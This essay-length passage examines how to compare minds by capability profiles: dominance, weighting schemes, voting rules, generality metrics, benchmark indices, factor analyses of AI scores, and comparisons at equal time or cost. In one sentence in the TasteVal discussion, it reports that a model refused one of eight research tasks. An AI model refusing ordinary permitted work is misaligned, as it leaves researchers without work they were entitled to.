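No rival's weighted gains are larger than its weighted losses. For example, a rival that loses 0.1 in an environment with a weight of 0.2, and loses nowhere else, can gain at most 0.4 in an environment with a weight of 0.05.

This is harder to achieve than ordinary Pareto optimality, and for most choices of weights a rock would fail. But the result depends on the weights. Suppose one environment has a weight of 0.999 and rewards an agent forever if it does nothing on the first step, and never otherwise. All the other environments share the remaining 0.001. A rock then scores above 0.999, and any agent that acts on the first step scores below 0.001.

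Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right positive weights for the environments. For AIXI, an environment's weight depends on the length of the program that produces it, and so on the programming language. With an unlucky language, AIXI itself scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Giving simple environments more weight doesn't settle which tasks matter, because someone still has to decide what counts as simple.

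### How the number of tasks matters

Dominance is rare even on an ordinary list of tasks, rather than every computable environment, if the list is long enough. Suppose two minds have random, unrelated scores on n tasks and never tie. Mind 1 wins each task with probability 1/2, so it wins all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The same is true of mind 2, so the probability that either dominates the other is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is 25% for three tasks and about 0.2% for ten.

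Real minds' scores are usually related, since someone who is good at one task is often good at others. We can model this by giving mind 1 the same advantage d on every task and adding random noise to each mind's score on each task. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s and is independent each time, the difference between two noise terms has standard deviation √2·s. Mind 1 then dominates with probability

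Φ(d/(√2·s))ⁿ,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Advantage d | Chance of winning one task | Dominates over 10 tasks | Dominates over 100 tasks | Dominates over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2·s | 84% | 18% | 0.000003% | Practically 0 |
| 2√2·s | 97.7% | 79% | 10% | Practically 0 |
| 3√2·s | 99.87% | 99% | 87% | 26% |
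| 4√2·s | 99.997% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

With an advantage of √2·s, mind 1 wins about 84 tasks out of 100 but almost never dominates. With three times that advantage, it usually dominates. So if neither mind dominates over a long list of tasks, we learn little about how far apart they are.

However, the advantage needed for dominance grows slowly with the number of tasks. For an even chance of dominating over 100 tasks, mind 1 needs an advantage of about 2.5 times √2·s. For a million tasks, it needs about 4.8 times √2·s, less than twice as much. If a machine were far enough ahead at everything, a sceptic would have to add an enormous number of ordinary tasks before expecting to find an exception.

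This depends on how the noise behaves. A bell curve almost never produces a very large quirk, but evolution and training do produce them, as with the squirrel's memory for acorns. It is also unrealistic to assume that one mind has the same advantage over another on every task when the two are built in very different ways. And if part of the noise is luck on the day of the test, repeating the test removes that part, but not a lasting gift for one task.

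### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans may not dominate chimpanzees on every set of mental tests, though most people would expect them to. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a trained chimpanzee did better than humans on a memory task. As *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes it, the numbers 1 to 9 appeared briefly at different places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order.

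But the humans had far less practice. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns replied in 2009 that two people who practised the task extensively became as accurate as the chimpanzee, Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result soon afterwards.

A later experiment, reported in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, timed four chimpanzees and five untrained people as they touched four numbers in order, with the numbers in full view. The people took about 1 second when all the numbers had one digit and about 1.5 seconds when all had two. Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 0.7 seconds in either case. The other two chimpanzees showed much the same pattern as the people. The experiment had too few participants to establish a difference between the species, but it suggests that some chimpanzees are faster at this task than some untrained adults.

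Whether humans dominate chimpanzees here depends partly on what the scores are meant to measure. Ayumu's win counts if they measure what each participant can do today. If they measure what each could learn to do, people should first get the same amount of practice, since practice is a budget and the original comparison gave the two species different amounts. The replies suggest that people would then at least catch up on accuracy.

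Suppose, though, that Ayumu would still be slightly faster than any human after equal practice. Humans and chimpanzees would then, strictly speaking, be incomparable, but that would be a poor summary because humans do far better on almost every other test.

### Near-dominance

We can relax the definition of dominance to cover such cases. Let *near-dominance* mean dominance with stated allowances, which can take two forms:

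- *Small losses.* Each task i has a tolerance tᵢ. Mind A nearly dominates mind B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ − tᵢ on every task and aⱼ > bⱼ + tⱼ on at least one.
- *Few exceptions.* A nearly dominates B if it loses on at most k tasks and wins on more than k.

In the model above, a mind with an advantage of 2√2·s has a 10% chance of dominating over 100 tasks. If we allow up to five exceptions, the chance of near-dominance is about 97%. If we instead allow losses of up to √2·s on any task, the chance is about 87%.

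Each version gives up something that makes dominance attractive. A tolerance needs a meaningful scale for each task, because stretching the scale changes what an allowance such as "five words fewer" means. The tasks don't need a common unit, since one can have a tolerance in words and another in seconds. Counting exceptions needs no scale, but it treats every exception alike, so if one driver beats another at everything except noticing pedestrians, that counts as only one exception.

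Mind A can also nearly dominate B, and B nearly dominate C, without A nearly dominating C. Suppose the tolerance for recall is five words, and A, B and C remember 52, 56 and 60. If A does much better than B on another task, and B much better than C, then each nearly dominates the next, but A is eight words behind C, which is more than the tolerance allows. Near-dominance can even form a circle. With one exception allowed, minds with the profiles (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) each nearly dominate the next, and the last nearly dominates the first. Circles are less of a worry when exceptions are rare. With 100 tasks, one exception allowed per comparison and no ties, a circle would need at least 100 minds.

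The no-free-lunch theorem allows near-dominance if small losses are tolerated. Wolpert and Macready point out that two algorithms with equal averages can still differ when compared problem by problem. One may win by a large margin on a few problems and lose by small margins on many others. If the tolerance is just above those small margins, that algorithm nearly dominates its rival even over all problems. Tolerating small losses helps less with Leike and Hutter's buddy environments, which can give the favoured policy a full score and its rival nothing.

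### Who chooses the tasks?

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by the range of tasks each requires: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They also separate definitions based on what a system can already do from those based on what it can learn.

They reject "anything at all" as impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This is a separate argument, since the theorem doesn't involve energy. The energy argument fails if a fixed fraction of the energy helps with every task, as in the earlier model of shared resources.

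In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued about the same question. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" at it because we lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports, he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that humans had invented chess at all.

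Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in print that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun repeated in February 2026 that people think they are general because they can imagine only problems they understand.

Much of this disagreement is about budgets. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun describes what it can do with the amounts it has, so both could be right. Their chess examples also involve different tasks. A chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show whether it could have invented a game that people still enjoy centuries later.

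Neither view helps much in deciding whether a machine could dominate humans. A machine can only tie or win on a task where humans get the lowest possible score, so tasks that people can't do at all never prevent a machine from dominating them. Tasks they do badly, such as echolocation, do little to prevent it either. The tasks that matter most are the ones people do well, so "anything humans can do" is the hardest fair test of whether a machine dominates us. If humans are good at very little, as LeCun argues, that test has fewer tasks.

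Even this list is too generous if it includes tasks such as unlocking your own phone. A reasonable rule would be to describe each task without mentioning who is taking the test, and to fix the list before seeing any results. This prevents either side from adding buddy environments when it starts to lose, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, requires the same judgement. They favour speed of learning as a measure because it avoids an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing tasks for it to learn.

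### Splitting tasks and weighting them

Someone who can't add tasks to the list may still be able to split the existing ones. Suppose A scores 90 in arithmetic and B scores 80, where each score is the average of an addition test and a division test. If A has 95 in addition and 85 in division, while B has 70 and 90, splitting arithmetic into the two tests makes A and B incomparable. But if A dominates B on the separate tests, A's average on any group of them is at least as high as B's. A claim of dominance is therefore stronger the more finely its tasks are divided.

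Splitting tasks finely enough makes dominance nearly impossible. If every exam question is a separate task, one lucky guess by the weaker student is enough to prevent it. It is sensible to stop splitting at the point where an advantage would no longer reappear on new questions of the same kind. For example, B's lead in division counts if B also does better on a second division test.

Splitting tasks also affects near-dominance if near-dominance is defined by counting exceptions. One loss in arithmetic becomes four if the list has separate entries for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Giving each entry a quarter of the weight would solve this, but the comparison would then require weights.

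If people agree on exact weights for the tasks, they can compare minds by a single number, the weighted average. If A dominates B, A has the higher weighted average for every choice of positive weights. The converse is also true, because if B beat A on even one task, putting nearly all the weight on that task would put B ahead. So if any positive weights are allowed, people can be sure of agreeing on which of two minds ranks higher only when one dominates the other. Narrowing the range of weights lets them rank more pairs, even without agreeing on exact weights.

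In the original table of three minds, A was better than C at chess and translation but worse at recall. With each column rescaled from 0 to 1, as before, A has the profile (1, 0, 1) and C has (0, 1, 0.6). If everyone agrees that recall deserves at most a quarter of the weight, A scores higher than C however they divide the rest. B, with the profile (0.4, 0, 0), still can't be ranked against C, because someone who cares about almost nothing but chess would choose B.

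## Whether one number can stand for a capability profile

To rank B against C, we would have to choose exact weights for chess, recall and translation. Those weights would also rank every other pair, which turns the partial order into a total one. For any finite list of minds, we can build a total order in which no mind ranks below one that it dominates. We put a mind that no other mind dominates at the top, cross it off the list and repeat with the rest.

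Several orders are usually consistent with dominance. The plain sum of the scores gave the order A, B, C, and the rescaled average gave A, C, B. An index with nearly all its weight on recall would give C, A, B. These are the only three of the six possible orders that keep A above B, and dominance gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Suppose two minds have the profiles (80, 40) and (60, 70) on two tasks. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their weighted averages are 40 + 40w and 70 − 10w. These are equal when w = 0.6. The second mind ranks higher below that weight, and the first ranks higher above it. Two people who agree about every score can therefore disagree about which mind is smarter if one sets w at 0.55 and the other at 0.65.

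The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. Suppose three minds have the profiles (90, 10), (10, 90) and (45, 45). No weighted average puts the balanced mind first, because its average is always 45 and one of the specialists always has at least 50. Multiplying the scores instead puts it first, with 2,025 to each specialist's 900. Both formulas rise with each score, so both rank a mind above any mind it dominates.

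As we saw for weighted averages, all indices that rise with each score are guaranteed to rank two different profiles the same way only when one dominates the other. So the choice of index doesn't affect the ranking when the minds form a *chain*, meaning that in every pair, one mind dominates the other. The further a group of minds is from a chain, the more its ranking depends on which index someone chooses.

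### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure, which Hoel used to argue that even Einstein would score poorly, is an index over all computable environments. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

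As with AIXI, the weights depend on the *reference machine*, the universal computer whose language the programs are written in. Suppose environment X takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and Y takes 14, so X has 16 times the weight of Y. An agent that earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y then scores higher than an agent with the opposite results. On another machine, Y may take 10 bits and X 14, which reverses the ranking.

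Any universal machine can imitate any other, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. But even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Samuel Alexander also objects, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, that an agent could do very badly in nearly every environment and still get an excellent score. The score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, and almost all environments are more complex than that.

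### Letting environments vote

Alexander's own proposal uses no weights. Instead, each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. A simple majority doesn't work as the voting rule, because it can rank agent A above B, B above C, and C above A. Near-dominance produced the same kind of cycle in the earlier example with three tasks.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. Suppose we want a voting rule that always produces a consistent ranking, follows the voters when they are unanimous, and ranks two candidates only by how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, the only such rule is to let one voter decide everything. If the voters are environments and the candidates are agents, this means ranking agents by their performance in a single environment. That would be a poor test of intelligence because, as Alexander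 shows, for any agent and any single environment, another agent can earn exactly as much by performing a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

With infinitely many voters, other rules exist. They rely on an *ultrafilter*, a list of which sets of environments are large enough to win a vote. It has to meet four conditions:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- Adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning.
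- The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- For every set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does.

Together, these conditions ensure that for any two agents A and B, exactly one of three sets is a winning set: the environments where A earns more, those where B earns more, or those where they tie. The ranking also has no cycles. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, A beats C in every environment that belongs to both sets, and those shared environments also form a winning set.

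To avoid a single deciding environment, Alexander uses a *free* ultrafilter, in which no finite set of environments wins. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one, so nobody can use the method to compare two actual agents. There are also many free ultrafilters, and which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on the one we use. Alexander thinks this is appropriate, since different ultrafilters might correspond to different kinds of intelligence. But we then have to choose an ultrafilter instead of weights.

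The method can also overlook dominance. If A beats B in a million environments and ties in all the rest, A dominates B, but the method yields a tie because the million environments are a finite set. The larger mind in the containment argument, which contains both A and B and always acts as whichever does better, also ties with one of them. Alexander proves that this is true of any agent that acts as A in some environments and as B in the others, however well it chooses.

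The construction does yield theorems. For example, suppose there are two pairs of agents, and in each pair, which member acts depends on whether the pair's first observation is an odd or even number. If each member of one pair is more intelligent than its counterpart in the other, then the first pair as a whole is more intelligent than the second. Alexander doubts that anyone will prove such results about Legg and Hutter's measure.

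### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe a mind with two numbers. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of that difficulty that the mind solves. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

*Generality* measures how closely the mind follows the rule of solving everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, the departure from this rule is the spread

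S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One mind solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Another mind solves half the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. The two are incomparable because the less general mind solves some very hard tasks and fails some very easy ones.

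If two minds both have infinite generality, the one with higher capability solves everything the other solves. Such minds can be ranked in a single order, and capability alone describes them completely. Generality therefore indicates how much a single number leaves out, and we can calculate it for one mind without comparing that mind with others.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to people, animals and AI systems. To compare different tests, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty.

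| Test | Who took it | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems, with a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
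| Primate cognition tests | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The letter series show why capability alone can mislead. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had very high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with such steps but failed easy ones without them. In object recognition, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and monkeys did consistently well on the easiest images, but the neural networks did not. On a set of simple learning tasks, though, basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

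If abilities traded off strongly, we might expect more capable minds to be less general. These tests showed little sign of this. The clearest exception was a set of programs that classified flowers, where the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. With a different measure of how hard each flower was to classify, it became 0.11.

This last result points to the main weakness of the approach, which is that it needs a scale of difficulty. If a task is hard for people and easy for machines, the same mind can look general on one scale and specialised on another. The two highest averages in the table also come from tests where difficulty was based on how well agents or animals had performed, so success falls with difficulty partly by construction.

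### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model m has one capability C and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and they predict the model's score as

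score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of a complete table, because most models have taken only some of the tests. To fill the gaps, the method uses models that took both an older and a newer benchmark to estimate how much harder the newer one is. It can therefore rank two models with no tests in common, which dominance can't do.

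On the scale in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. It also predicts a higher score for GPT-5 on every other benchmark with a positive slope. Under the formula, AI models therefore form a chain, in which each model dominates every model with lower capability.

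Ho and colleagues use a single number to represent a model's capabilities for simplicity, though they say it can't fully capture them. The simplification still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explains 71%.

The index also predicts models' time horizons, which it wasn't fitted to. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. Capability on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

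The remaining errors suggest that developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google more on images.

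If a Claude model and a Gemini model had the same capability on the index, the formula would predict equal scores on every benchmark. With errors like these, the Claude model would be better at coding and the Gemini model better at GeoBench, so the two would be incomparable. An index can predict most scores accurately and still hide that two models are incomparable, especially when it places them close together.

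### How much one factor explains

Researchers also test whether one number is enough by looking for patterns in the scores themselves. They calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. The figures from the two methods aren't directly comparable, because a factor may explain most of the shared variation but much less of the total.

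Several recent analyses find one dominant dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks, including academic questions, coding and simulated professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered only creativity, in six domains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used a small set of older models and five benchmarks.

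| Analysis | Models | Tests | Total variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

(Zhu's 96 include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.) For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for tests of people at 40–60%.

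Researchers disagree more about how many further dimensions there are. A common method keeps a dimension only if it explains more of the variation than it would in random data of the same size. By this rule, Zhu found one dimension, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three, although the first explained almost 70% of the variation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five among 4,395 models. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports eight, using a more lenient rule. Part of the disagreement comes from sample size, since a small secondary ability is easier to tell from chance with thousands of models than with 96.

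Zhu also tested whether the smaller dimensions are useful. He hid each of four benchmarks of professional or practical work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

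### How often one model would dominate another

Even when one dimension explains most of the variation in scores, most pairs of models may not be ranked by dominance. The typical correlation between two of Zhu's benchmarks is 0.79. If every pair of 12 tests had exactly this correlation and scores followed bell curves, one of two randomly chosen models would dominate the other about 42% of the time. This is far more than the 0.05% expected with unrelated tests, but most pairs would still be incomparable.

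How often the better model dominates depends heavily on how far apart the two models are. It dominates about 3% of the time if their common factor differs by half a standard deviation, 34% if it differs by one, and 96% if it differs by two. A large gap on a good index is therefore strong evidence of dominance on tests like these, while a small gap is almost no evidence. This is a reason to be more careful with rankings of the latest models, which are often close together, than with comparisons between models several years apart.

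### Does the common factor reflect budgets?

The models in these samples differ greatly in size, training and release date. As in the earlier model of acquisition and allocation, these differences can make all the scores rise together across models even if each model gains some abilities at the expense of others. A dominant factor is therefore weak evidence against tradeoffs within a model.

Later models usually benefit from more computation, better data and better methods, so release date is a rough measure of all three. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the dominant factor. When he removed the time trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the share of total variation explained by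 one dimension fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations between his benchmarks stayed positive.

Kearns measured one part of the budget more directly, using the number of parameters. Across 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation was 0.64. After he adjusted for each model's size, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. If we repeat the calculation above for 19 tests, one of two random models dominates the other about 20% of the time when the correlation is 0.64 and about 9% when it is 0.48. Size therefore seems to account for a good part, but not all, of the apparent chain.

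Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion produced by size, but his evidence is less convincing. In his basic analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In his preferred model, which includes size and allows for the way scores level off near their limits, the largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The same model without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor seems to have split because of how he transformed the scores, and adding size made almost no difference. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the dominant factor stronger.

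Adjusting for size doesn't make budgets equal, because two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text. Suppose every model divided the same total resources among n tasks, with none shared between tasks. If the amounts vary across models to the same degree for every task, the average correlation between the amounts two tasks receive must be −1/(n − 1). This is −1 for two tasks but only about −0.06 for 19. Even pure competition between tasks would therefore be hard to see in a large set of tests, and a modest difference in how well developers use their resources could hide it.

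The same arithmetic undermines one of Krakauer's arguments for specialisation. He removed the dominant dimension from his five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But the dominant dimension gave nearly equal weight to all five benchmarks, so what remained of each model's scores had to add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, the average correlation must then be close to −1/4, whether or not abilities compete.

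The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Scores on two harder tests of mathematics and science were still positively correlated, as were scores on tests of school arithmetic and programming, but models that scored higher on one group of tests tended to score lower on the other. This suggests that some models are relatively better at one kind of task than the other. It doesn't show that improving at one made any model worse at the other.

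Krakauer also reports that the common factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following months and 64% from September 2024. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models respectively. Several of the tests had also become too easy, and when every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Zhu's figure of 79%, from newer models and a broader set of tests, suggests that the common factor hasn't disappeared.

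Positive correlations among models with equal budgets would suggest that some developers get more out of the same resources than others, so some models are below the frontier. To find out whether models on the frontier trade one ability for another, researchers would need to train many models with the same computation and data allowance, vary only the mixture of tasks, and compare the best model for each mixture. The experiments on languages described earlier did something close to this, but nobody can do it with a table of scores from commercial models, because their budgets are mostly secret.

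## Comparing minds at equal time, cost or energy

When we don't know the budgets behind two scores, we can't tell whether the higher-scoring mind used its resources well or just had more of them. Researchers can avoid this by giving both minds the same budget, and they learn more if they repeat the comparison at several budgets. Each score in a capability profile then becomes a curve showing how well the mind does on that task with an hour, a day or a month.

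### Three ways to rank two minds

Once we have such curves, we can ask which of two minds is better in three ways:

- *At one stated budget.* Give both minds the same amount, such as eight hours, and check whether one profile dominates the other.
- *At every equal budget.* One mind has to dominate the other whatever the shared budget is. If there is only one task, this means that the curves never meet.
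- *With the budgets they actually have.* Compare the first mind's profile at its own budget with the second mind's profile at its own budget.

These can all disagree, even on a single task. Suppose three programmers get the following scores after working on a project for 1, 4 or 16 hours:

| Programmer | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Hours actually available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 40 | 50 | 60 | 1 |
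| Finn | 30 | 40 | 50 | 16 |
| Gil | 10 | 45 | 90 | 4 |

With four hours each, Eve comes first, Gil second and Finn last. With the hours they actually have, Eve scores 40, Gil 45 and Finn 50, which reverses the order. Eve beats Finn at every equal budget in the table but loses to him when each uses the hours they actually have. Eve is ahead of Gil at 1 and 4 hours but behind him at 16, so neither ranks higher at every equal budget.

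Ranking one mind above another at every equal budget is very demanding, because it is dominance with each combination of task and budget counted as a separate task. Suppose each mind gains a fixed number of points whenever its budget doubles. If one mind starts 6 points ahead but gains 5 points per doubling while its rival gains 7, the rival catches up after three doublings, at 8 times the original budget. Whenever two minds gain at different rates, their score curves cross at some budget unless the scores reach a ceiling first, though that budget may be too small or too large to matter.

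### People and machines with the same hours

The best-known example of people overtaking machines as the time budget grows comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024. When both had two hours per task, the best AI agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Neither side was better at every time budget, so reporting only the two-hour result would have been misleading.

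More recent agents do better over long periods, at least on part of a researcher's job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks. The human or model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. Each run ended after 40 hours of use on an H100 AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

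Jaffe and Sherburn fix the score and compare the budgets needed to reach it. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is an average, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 dominates the experts. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusal as missing data. If we counted it as a failure, the experts would win that task.

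The multiplier also depends on where along the curves the comparison is made. For the most recent models, part of it is indirect, because it combines a model's advantage over an older model with the older model's advantage over the experts. Progress looks faster when measured by the multiplier than by final scores. In the same runs, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months. If an expert's score rises slowly near the end, a model that does slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

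People still do better on some practical work. *Buildrix* (2026) compares agents with engineers on eight tasks in building engineering, such as predicting how many people will occupy a building the next day. The engineers averaged 84 and the agents 78, although the agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks. An agent's run cost between $0.20 and $1.22 on average, depending on the task, which would pay for about a minute of an engineer's time. At equal cost, the agents would therefore win easily, even though the engineers did better when each side used as much as it needed.

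### When models change places

Researchers can trace the curves in more detail for AI models, because they can rerun a model with a different limit as often as they can afford. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with full time limits ranging from 4 to 18 hours. Each model's time limit started at 1/128 of the full time and doubled at each step.

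OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Astra gained about 5 points from each doubling of the time limit, while the gain for Anthropic's models rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Even at the full limit, Fable scored higher on only 16 of the 26 tasks, so it almost certainly didn't dominate Astra.

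Different models did best under other budgets. Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached, and Fable overtook it only by using more tokens. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, did best from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt. Astra used fewer tokens than Sol but cost more than four times as much in full-length runs, because its tokens are more expensive.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *ScienceIDE*, where they gave models an hour for each of 85 tasks in scientific software. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and the older Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%. Fable also cost more than twice as much, at an estimated $7.90 per task compared with $3.56 for Astra.

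However, Geng and colleagues read these curves from one-hour runs and didn't rerun the models with shorter limits. A model might have worked differently if it had been told it had only ten minutes. In a study by Cole and colleagues, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft design when it was told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the runs still finished within four hours. None of the runs reached its limit, so the only difference was what the model had been told.

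A budget can also be split into several short attempts or used for one long one. In RE-Bench, some agents did best with many half-hour attempts. Cole and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tasks with Opus 5.5 and Sol. One full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the better of two half-length runs, as chosen by the models using the test cases available to them. A curve based only on short attempts would therefore have understated both models' performance.

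Extra time can change what a mind is best at. *AutoDataBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model Kimi K3 wrote data to train another model on three groups of tasks. With 45 minutes, it scored 0.31, 0.06 and 0.18 on the three groups. With 180 minutes, it scored 0.56, 0.44 and 0.62, so the third group went from its second-best to its best. A capability profile describes a mind at one budget, and the mind's strengths may differ at another.

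### Erdős problems at $300 each

In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unresolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on them in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of work.

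Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all the attempts, it settled five problems at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. They don't treat the five as a score, because the budgets, the setup and the number of attempts varied from problem to problem.

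The $300 limit affected the result. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at the prices of an older model, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Unsuccessful attempts therefore ran until they had cost $545 to $572. In one attempt, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931, but the attempt cost $405, so they excluded it from the score. With a limit of $500, the same run would have counted as three successes.

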